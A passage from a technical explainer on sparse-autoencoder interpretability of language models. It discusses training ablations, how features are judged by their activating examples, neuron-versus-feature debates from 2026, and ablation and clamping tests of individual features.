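Nanda also suggested training the SAE on the MLP's output instead of its neurons. His model's 2,048 neurons feed into a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the directions in neuron space have no effect on anything later, and an SAE trained on the neurons uses capacity to reconstruct them. The same proportion holds for Anthropic's model, which has 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions.

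### Which parts of the recipe matter

The missing ablations left others to test each part of the recipe. In December 2023, a post on the forum LessWrong used experiments on Nanda's one-layer model to rank five parts by their effect on L0 and loss recovered. Width ranked first and resampling second.

It reported that, in SAEs with 131,072 features, restarting dead features with random weights, as Nanda had done, recovered much less of the loss than a version of Anthropic's resampling procedure. Nanda's shortcut may therefore have contributed to the size of his rare cluster, as he had suspected.

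Learning-rate warmup, which Bricken and colleagues do not mention, ranked third. The learning rate started at a tenth of its normal value and rose over 1,000 steps, both at the start of training and after every resampling. This helped noticeably in the widest SAEs, though less than the choice of resampling method.

The learning rate came fourth, and the results on it are harder to reconcile. Bricken and colleagues found that lower rates gave a lower loss and more real features. In the LessWrong experiments, lower rates left more features active without recovering more of the loss. But those runs stopped early, and Anthropic's advice applies only to runs with enough steps, so the findings may be compatible.

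The post covers shuffling last, and its results directly contradict the original. Bricken and colleagues had designed their dataset to mix contexts, and they had advised Nanda to keep tokens from the same text out of the same batch. But three SAEs trained without a shuffled buffer had a better balance of L0 and loss recovered than the runs with every other improvement. The post's author was surprised and did not recommend giving up shuffling. Most of the runs used about 245 million tokens, 3 per cent of Anthropic's total, and the order of the documents was still random. L0 and loss recovered also don't measure whether the unshuffled SAEs had learned worse features, and the author expected many of those features to respond to only one token.

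## Judging features by their activating examples

Researchers interpret an SAE's features by reading the text that activates them, as they have long done with single neurons. By 2023 they knew that this method could be misleading.

### Building a feature page

Bricken and colleagues published a page for every feature in 90 SAEs. They ran the language model and the SAE over 100 million tokens of training text, recorded each feature's activation on each token, and kept the excerpts with the highest values. They used only ten tokens from each context, so the sample covers 10 million contexts. This also means one long document can supply at most ten of a feature's examples. Each excerpt shows the chosen token and four tokens on either side, with an orange background on the tokens where the feature is active.

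Even a sample of this size contains few examples of rare features. A feature with a density of one in a million is active on about 100 tokens in the sample. If most of those activations are weak, only a few will be close to the maximum.

The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes, meaning those it makes more likely to come next. In a one-layer model, a chain of multiplications gives a good approximation:

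$$w = d\, W_{\text{down}}\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

Here $d$ is the feature's decoder column, written as a row. The MLP's output weights $W_{\text{down}}$ turn it into a contribution to the residual stream, $L$ approximates the model's last normalisation step, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the result into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the prediction, so Bricken and colleagues shift the weights so that their median is zero. If a token has a weight of 0.5 and the feature's activation is 4, the feature adds 2 to the token's logit. That multiplies the token's odds relative to a token of weight zero by $e^2$, about 7.4.

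SAE training never uses $W_{\text{down}}$ or $W_{\text{unembed}}$, so if a feature is active on DNA sequences and also promotes tokens such as AGT, the match is some evidence that the model uses the feature and that the SAE has not merely found a pattern in the text. The list of promoted tokens is less informative in a deeper model because it leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

Nine tokens of text can be too few to show why a feature activated. A feature for "the" in physics may have excerpts with no physics words, because the model's attention picked up the subject from a paragraph earlier, and the reader then sees only a feature for "the". The problem is worse for scripts that the tokenizer splits finely. Many Arabic letters take two tokens each, so a window may hold only four or five letters, fewer than some single words contain. The window also doesn't show how far into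 a passage the token is, which matters for the DNA feature because it can stay inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence.

### Choosing which features to read

Nobody reads the examples for thousands of features, so the conclusions depend on how features are chosen. Bricken and colleagues first removed the dead and ultralow-density features from their main SAE, which left 3,636 of 4,096. A claim about all the remaining features should then rest on a random sample. If a reader finds 40 of 50 randomly chosen features interpretable, the true share is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. That range applies only to features that passed the filter, so a report that doesn't mention the filter overstates the result.

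A researcher looking for a particular concept can instead run a text containing it through the model and the SAE, and list the features that are active on that text. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, calls this "search via inference". It also offers a button for a random feature and a search through written explanations. Its collections include SAEs that Alibaba released in May 2026 for its model Qwen3.5-9B. The most active feature on a prompt may have little to do with the concept, since some features are active on almost any text of the same kind. Running a similar prompt without the concept helps to rule these out.

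A feature found in this way is evidence only that the SAE contains at least one feature of this sort. Bricken and colleagues say they chose the features for their detailed studies, such as those for Arabic script and DNA, because these were easy to analyse. If only 1 per cent of the 3,636 features were interpretable, there would still be 36 of them, more than enough for an impressive set of case studies. Showing that such a feature exists can still be useful. When the team looked for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples, they found just one, and only one of its 20 examples was in Arabic script. The SAE had revealed something that the neurons' top examples did not show.

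### The interpretability illusion

A feature's top examples can look coherent even when its weaker ones do not. For example, a neuron's activation might reach 10 on song titles and 6 on dates, in a body of text where dates are a hundred times more common. Its top 20 examples would all be song titles, even though nearly all its activating examples would be dates. Bricken and colleagues thought that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic for this reason, and that their own earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples.

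The choice of text can also make top examples misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer vector for the special token at the start of the input, and treated each of the vector's 768 positions as a neuron.

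On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and were about historical events. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these sources would have reached a clear and confident interpretation, but it would have been different for each source.

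To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
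|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The top sentences for random directions, in the second row of the table, were as coherent as those for the neurons, even though nobody trained these directions to mean anything. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special to the model.

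Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the coherence mainly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so its vectors form clusters. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, which share a topic. Each source occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the far end differs from one source to the next. The annotators also contributed to the coherence, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, which suggests that some people see patterns more readily than others.

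Some directions do carry a stable meaning, though a list of ten sentences is a poor way to find them. The team divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. In any single source, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.6 per cent of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources, half of them rising and half falling, but that is far above chance for four sources at once.

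It is uncertain how far this carries over to SAEs. Every sentence has some value along a BERT direction, but an SAE feature is inactive on most text. The study also used whole sentences, while a feature page uses tokens. But the experiment varied only the source of the text and looked only at top examples. Inspecting weak activations from a single source would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221. A feature page therefore needs varied text as well as the full range of activations. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, which at least mixes many sources.

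### Sampling the whole range

To cover a feature's full range of activations, Bricken and colleagues divided the span from zero to its maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. For the invented neuron above, each interval would be about 0.9 wide. Song titles would fill the top four intervals, and dates would start to appear in the next one down.

If a reader drew active tokens at random, most would come from the bottom of the activation range, and strong activations might not appear at all. Equal intervals are a compromise that gives the lowest interval the same weight as the highest, even if the lowest holds most of the active tokens. Bricken and colleagues defend the emphasis on strong activations because these have larger effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model this follows from the near-linear path to the output, but they say the argument isn't conclusive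 for deeper models.

They scored the examples with a six-item rubric. The annotator first forms an interpretation from the promoted tokens and from examples across all the intervals, then rates one interval at a time. The right-hand column of the table shows the rubric applied to an interval near the middle of an invented feature's range.

| Item | Points | Invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form an interpretation | none | "Names of months in dates" |
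| 2. Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 2: the verb "may" turns up in places |
| 3. Fit of the highlighted tokens | 0–5 | 4: all are months except one "may" |
| 4. Fit of the promoted tokens | 0–3 | 2: mostly days and years, with two unrelated tokens |
| 5. If some promoted tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly separate in size from the others? | 0 or 1 | 1: the two unrelated tokens have much smaller weights |
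| 6. Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 | 3: months in dates are a narrow category |
| Total | maximum 14 | 12 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because item 5 does not apply when item 4 gets full marks. A score above 8 meant, "very subjectively", that a feature was quite interpretable.

Weak intervals can still pass that threshold. Only item 3 depends directly on the highlighted tokens in the interval, since the promoted tokens and the interpretation belong to the feature as a whole. If almost every highlighted token in a lower interval of the invented feature were the verb "may", item 3 might fall to 1, and the total would still be 9. An interval with no fitting tokens could also reach 9 if the other items got full marks, although a careful annotator would presumably lose confidence before then.

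### The blinded test

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Intervals of higher activation fitted the interpretations better than lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may lie at a slight angle to the one it should match, so other properties of the text activate it weakly.

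A difference of 12 points on a 14-point scale is too large to be a matter of taste, and the blinding rules out simple favouritism. But Jermyn was the only annotator, so we can't tell whether a second person would have given similar scores. In the BERT study, two people judged every set and disagreed on 8 per cent of the neurons and 18 per cent of the random directions. Jermyn had also helped to write the rubric and had worked with these features for months.

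The blinding may have been imperfect. A typical neuron in this model was active on about 42 per cent of random tokens, while most features were active on fewer than one in a thousand, so a rater who knew the material could probably guess that a jumble of unrelated excerpts came from a neuron. The sample was also smaller than the number of intervals suggests. On average, only about two and a half of the 11 intervals were scored for each feature or neuron, and intervals from the same feature are not independent because they share an interpretation and a list of promoted tokens. The team considered the sample small and added scoring by a language model, which also favoured the features.

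The result also concerns 512 neurons in a one-layer model. This limitation mattered little for three years because other evidence supported the same conclusion. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

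### The 2026 case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that OpenAI project, argued that the field had misread neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the AI company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones, and that he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. Neuron activations in the 2023 model were never negative, but many current models multiply two numbers to get each activation, and the product can have either sign. A page that ranks examples from zero to the maximum shows only the positive pole of such a neuron.

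Cammarata also revisits the image model Inception v1. He now thinks that its famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both contain, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026). He attributes the confusing neurons in the model's last layers to faults in its architecture. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, evidence from old networks is weak evidence about current ones. For example, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, but it studied AlexNet, an image model from 2012.

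The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, which he treats as offshoots of the main job. Some of its other activations looked unrelated until he saw that the next word was "boat", which his tool had left out because it used only the preceding text. A feature page with four tokens on each side would have included that word. Readers who count steam engines as an offshoot of the *Titanic* will find fewer polysemantic neurons than readers who don't, and the same is true of SAE features.

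The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those MLPs to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped its activations by function. Most neurons had either a single group or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest.

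Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. When the team substituted these predictions for the activations of a disabled neuron, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such substitute could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

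Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1 per cent of passages, and the judging model is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is strongly active. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six would be right. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss is also not obviously small. With the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues, a seemingly minor increase in loss was equivalent to losing 90 per cent of the pretraining compute.

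inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5 per cent, well above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept. The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so there is more to read in a large model even if each neuron is clear.

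The source of the text is also a concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and proposes trying its methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These are sensible tests of any description drawn from activating examples, because interpretability matters most when a model receives unusual input.

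Other critics were blunter. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals is understood by anyone. His estimate is compatible with most of Goodfire's numbers, because someone can describe every neuron in a network without knowing how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

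Some independent work does support Goodfire. As part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its activating examples make it look polysemantic, but its output is the same in both cases. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron adds John when its activation is negative, so a page of its highest positive activations would have shown the wrong text.

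### Neurons as the baseline for SAEs

These results don't show that the 2023 scores were wrong. Goodfire's case rests on strong activations, whereas Jermyn also looked at weak ones, but this difference probably doesn't explain why his neurons scored 0. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Percentiles are based on the number of activations, whereas the 2023 intervals divide up the range of their values. If a neuron's maximum is 10 and its 97th percentile is 2, about nine of the 11 intervals lie above the 97th percentile. Unless the neurons of the 2023 model had a very different distribution of activations, most of the intervals Jermyn could draw from were in the strong range.

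The size of the model is a more likely reason. Cammarata found that neurons cover broader categories when a network has less capacity, and a 512-neuron layer trained on 100 billion tokens of varied text has very little. The readers also had different tools. Jermyn had nine-token excerpts and a list of promoted tokens, while Goodfire's agents could run experiments and trace each neuron's connections. To tell how much of the improvement comes from the neurons and how much from the tools, someone would have to apply the same method to the neurons and the SAE features of one current model.

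Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for one task in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject. They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones, set all others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, a set as small as the one needed when the units were SAE features.

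Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the MLP's outputs as neurons, even though the MLP's last matrix has already mixed the neurons together at that point. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix and needed about a hundred times fewer units. A better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap. Bricken and colleagues had already used the activations before the matrix in 2023, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The comparison also counts units without measuring whether people can interpret them.

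Unlike SAE features, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their top examples, descriptions and outputs, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An SAE for an MLP now has to improve on the same model's neurons by enough to justify the extra training and reconstruction error. A fair comparison shows examples of both positive and negative neuron activations, and spends as much effort on reading the neurons as on reading the SAE's features. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so an SAE trained there needs a different baseline.

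## Testing what a feature responds to and what it does, from 2023

A description based on activating examples is only a guess, because the same examples usually fit several descriptions. To test it, researchers look for text on which those descriptions disagree, and they change the feature's activation to see what happens to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues did both for four features of their one-layer model, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. They tried to establish five claims about each:

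1. Specificity: when the feature is active, the concept is usually present.
2. Sensitivity: when the concept is present, the feature is usually active.
3. Downstream effect: the feature changes the model's output in a way that suits the concept.
4. No single neuron does the same job.
5. Universality: an SAE trained on a different model finds a similar feature.

The claims about neurons and other models are more about the SAE than about the description of the feature. A feature that copied a neuron would make the SAE unnecessary, and one that appeared in only one training run might be an accident of that run. The team was most careful about specificity, because a feature that is active only on one rare kind of text cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

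### Scoring text with a likelihood ratio

Measuring specificity over millions of tokens requires a program that can decide whether each token belongs to the concept. Bricken and colleagues used a proxy, a score that is easy to compute for any string $s$:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}.$$

The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the string in, say, a DNA sequence divided by its probability in the training text as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely in DNA than elsewhere. A feature in this model adds to the logits roughly in proportion to its activation, so the team expected activations to track log probabilities and chose a logarithm for the score.

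To estimate $P(s)$, they multiply the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. For DNA, they calculate the numerator as if A, T, C and G each had probability ¼, so the string CAT has probability 1/64. If CAT made up one token in 100,000 of the training text, the ratio would be about 1,560 and its natural logarithm about 7.4, so the ordinary word CAT in capitals would count as DNA. To avoid this, they always score at least two tokens together.

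Arabic is easier because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals

$$\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The team sets the numerator to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Since Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, the score is about 6.6 for Arabic strings and −16.4 for others. For tokens that contain only part of a character, the numerator is the share of the token's occurrences that belong to Arabic script. A feature's activation can depend on earlier tokens, so the team scores different stretches of text ending at the current token and keeps the highest score.

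### The Arabic-script feature

Arabic script makes up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times its share of the training text. The proportion rises from 25 per cent for the weakest activations to 98 per cent for those above 5, so most of the feature's total activation falls on Arabic text.

A feature can be highly specific and still have low sensitivity. A feature that was active on one Arabic token in a thousand and on nothing else would be perfectly specific. The Arabic feature studied here does miss some Arabic text. In the team's random examples, it is inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second Arabic feature is active in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a letter in two, the main feature is usually active only on the second half, and a third feature is active on the first.

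The feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy across 40 million tokens. This correlation depends on both specificity and sensitivity. If the feature were either on or off, its correlation with a rare concept would be about the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. This estimate is rough because the activations vary in strength.

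The feature's output weights, which show how much it promotes each possible next token, help test whether the model uses the feature. They are close to zero for most of the vocabulary. A small, separate group of tokens, mainly Arabic characters and fragments of them, has much higher weights. This group includes the two bytes that often form the first half of an Arabic letter. Promoting them makes sense because the feature is usually active at the end of a letter.

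Output weights can still exaggerate a feature's effect. The activations might be too small to matter, or other features might already have made Arabic tokens so unlikely that a small push changes nothing. The team therefore ablated the feature, which means removing its contribution while the model runs. They ran the model as far as the MLP, calculated the feature's activation $f$ on each token, and subtracted its contribution along the decoder direction $d$:

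$$x' = x - f d.$$

Then they ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the log probability of each token in the text. Everything else in the activation vector stays in place, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the change is due to this feature alone. In one short Arabic passage, ablation made every token in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

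While the model generated text, they also pinned the feature, which means they fixed its activation at the highest value they had observed. The prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation. With the feature pinned, the model generated text that matched the team's interpretation of the feature instead of continuing the sequence.

### Neurons and a second model

In the feature's decoder column, 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. If the feature simply copied a single neuron, one coefficient would be near 1 and the rest near 0. A combination of neurons could still cancel out to mimic one neuron, so Bricken and colleagues also looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's. That neuron responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic accounts for only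 a small share of its examples. Nanda's replication suggests that this is typical. Single neurons could account for about 4 per cent of his features and groups of two to ten for another 4 per cent, while the remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons.

For the last claim, the team trained a second transformer on the same data with a different random seed, then trained an SAE on it. The activations of the closest feature in that SAE have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature, and the new feature is somewhat more specific at low activations. The output weights of the two features have a correlation of only 0.23, although both features promote Arabic tokens. This correlation is low because most tokens in the vocabulary have small weights that differ between the models like random noise, and these tokens dominate the calculation.

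In an extreme case, two features respond to "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights are negatively correlated. Both features still promote the full stop that comes next, so correlating output weights is a poor way to check whether two features have the same effect.

Across all features of the main SAE, the median correlation with the best match in the second model is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This shows that most features do not depend entirely on the random seed. But the two models learned from the same text. As with Nanda's rare features, agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses a feature than ablation and pinning are.

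### When the proxy is at fault

The four features score very differently against their proxies:

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with counterpart in second model | What the most similar neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Several languages other than English |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Mostly things other than DNA |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Several languages (the same neuron as for Arabic) |
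| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Base64, but also code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |

Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 feature's low correlation of 0.38 mostly to the proxy. The proxy treats base64 as a random string of letters, digits and two symbols, so it gives a high score to many strings of letters and digits that are rare in ordinary text, such as hexadecimal numbers, which use only the digits and the letters A to F. The SAE has a separate feature for hexadecimal strings, so the base64 feature is correctly inactive on them, but each one lowers its correlation with the proxy. The base64 feature itself accounts for part of the low correlation, because the SAE's separate feature for digits covers part of each base64 string.

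For DNA, the team read examples on which the feature and the proxy disagreed. In all but two, the feature had correctly identified DNA that the proxy missed because the text didn't fit its strict alphabet, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The feature is also active on the characters 5'-, which introduce a sequence but are not part of it. Turning the feature off there makes the letters that follow harder to predict, which is evidence that this activity is also related to DNA.

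A low correlation is a reason to read the cases where the feature and the proxy disagree before rejecting a description. But a researcher can defend almost any description by blaming the proxy after seeing the result, so a corrected proxy needs to be tested on new text.

### Concepts without a proxy

No short program can recognise text about fantasy games, to take an example from Bricken and colleagues. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, faced this problem with most of their features, which came from SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For the features they examined one by one, they concentrated on specificity and downstream effect. To measure specificity, they replaced the proxy with a judge, the language model Claude 3 Opus, which compared a feature's description with the text that activated it:

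| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the highlighted tokens |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted tokens, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions well, and weaker ones fitted less well. Some weak activations were still loosely related. The transit feature, for example, responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The team had picked these features because they were easy to describe, so the scores are weak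 evidence about the average feature.

The rubric also cannot show why weak activations fit less well. The model might use a weak activation to represent a related idea or low confidence. The SAE might also have separated its features badly, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that strong activations do not reveal.

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure. It requires a fair sample of text containing the concept, and whoever writes or selects that text can easily favour obvious cases. A feature may also represent something narrower than its description, and so miss much of the text that the description covers. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is an easy test, because an encyclopedia's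 opening sentence defines its subject. Measurements of sensitivity at scale came later.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used the rubric in reverse by writing sentences to fit each of its four scores. They tested a feature of the open model Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic description "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature's highest and average activations both rose with each step up in score. Because the sentences are based on the description rather than the feature's own examples, this method can also reveal relevant text that the feature misses. In a passage set in a café, the feature did not respond to "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

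Another feature in the same model is described as "references to coffee", but it is also active on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". A third is described as responding to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it is also active on "exposure" in photography. A judge that sees only passages about coffee has no reason to reject the coffee description. Testing a word that fits a different explanation of the same examples reveals the error.

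### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues worked in this way on a feature they found with a faulty Python function:

```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

The feature was active from the misspelt variable onwards. The team then tried to rule out several narrower or broader readings.

| Possible reading | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in Python | Inactive on the same mistake in the languages C and Scheme | Active |
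| Misspellings in general | Active on "turn rihgt" in directions written in English | Inactive |
| Misspellings in code | Inactive on a division by zero, or on a request to repeat a word −1 times | Active |

They also looked through the feature's activating examples and found array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number, and false assertions such as 1 == 2. They concluded that the feature represents a wide variety of errors in code. They did not claim that it covers every error, and suspected that other features represent specific kinds of error.

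The results of these tests allow at least one other interpretation, in which the feature might represent an upcoming error message rather than the error in the code. The prompts with the misspelt variable are terminal sessions in which someone goes on to run or compile the faulty code, so an error message is likely to follow. One way to test this interpretation would be to put the same function in a textbook chapter, where no message would follow.

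To find out what the feature does, the team clamped it, setting its activation to a chosen value on every token. They got two results, both consistent with either reading of the feature. With correct code and the feature at three times its observed maximum, the model produced an error message that Python could not add two integers. With faulty code and the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model printed 3, the answer the correct function would have given.

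A third experiment favours the team's interpretation. They added the symbol Python displays when it is ready for a new line of code, and again clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum. The model rewrote the function without the misspelling, which is harder to explain if the feature only signals a coming error message. But the team describes the behaviour as somewhat delicate, because it depends on the details of the prompt.

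Tests of a feature for addition leave less room for other interpretations. The feature is active on the function name "bar" when the code defines `bar` as addition, and inactive when it defines `bar` as multiplication. It is also active when `bar` only calls another function that adds, even though its definition contains no plus sign. When the feature was clamped to five times its maximum, the model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

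### What ablation and clamping can show

Activating examples show what triggers a feature. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. Ablation tests whether the model uses the feature by removing a naturally occurring activation and measuring how the output changes.

The features with the largest effect on a model's output are often not the most active ones. In one experiment, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Researchers ablated each active feature separately and measured the effect on the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. The five largest effects came from features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength, and the California feature ranked 97th. Only three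 of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each feature, so the team often chose which features to ablate using attribution, an estimate that needs less computation. Attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes along the feature's direction. If the activation is 4 and the preference for Sacramento rises by 0.5 per unit, removing the feature should lower the preference by about 2. On two test prompts, the correlation with the measured effects of ablation was 0.81 for attribution and only 0.12 for activation. The team calls the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked and found fewer interesting intermediate steps with other prompts.

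Ablation can also miss a feature that matters, because removing one of two features that carry the same information may change little. A large effect does not confirm a feature's description, because the model can rely heavily on a feature that researchers have misunderstood.

Clamping changes the feature's contribution from $fd$ to $cd$, where $c$ is the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the activation vector alone:

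$$x' = x + (c - f)d.$$

Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go outside the observed range to get interesting results, and typically tried values from −10 to 10 times the observed maximum, although negative values never occur naturally. They suspect that such extreme values are necessary because related features are normally active together, while clamping changes only one. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Clamping features to around a hundred times their maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

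The team regards its clamping results as compelling evidence that the descriptions match how the model uses the features. The results are some evidence of this, because the descriptions came from activating examples alone and the effects on the output could have failed to match them. But clamping a feature at five times its maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text is unlikely to produce, so the experiment shows that the direction can steer the model, not that the model uses it at normal strength. Pinning a feature at its observed maximum, as Bricken and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the feature would normally be inactive on a list of numbers.

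Directions that do not come from an SAE can also steer a model. For each of seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activation vectors of a few examples with the concept and a few without it. Two of these directions steered the model as well as the SAE features did, and five had no useful effect. This favours the features only slightly, because directions based on so few examples are a weak baseline.

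Clamping can also help correct a feature's description. When Ronge and colleagues steered their "references to coffee" feature strongly downwards, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". This matched what the feature responds to, but not its label.

A failure to steer is harder to interpret. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the amount of steering a feature needs depends partly on how close other features' decoder directions are to its own, which has nothing to do with whether the feature's description is right. Ronge and colleagues also observed that steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, while steering in late layers had little effect. Steering harder is not a reliable remedy, since *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that strong clamping pushed the model out of its normal operating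 range with every SAE method tested.

### Features that predict wrong answers

Researchers looking for the features behind a model's mistakes need to distinguish features that respond to mistakes from features that cause them. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in the open models Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They measured each model's preference as the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. The model chooses correctly when this margin is positive.

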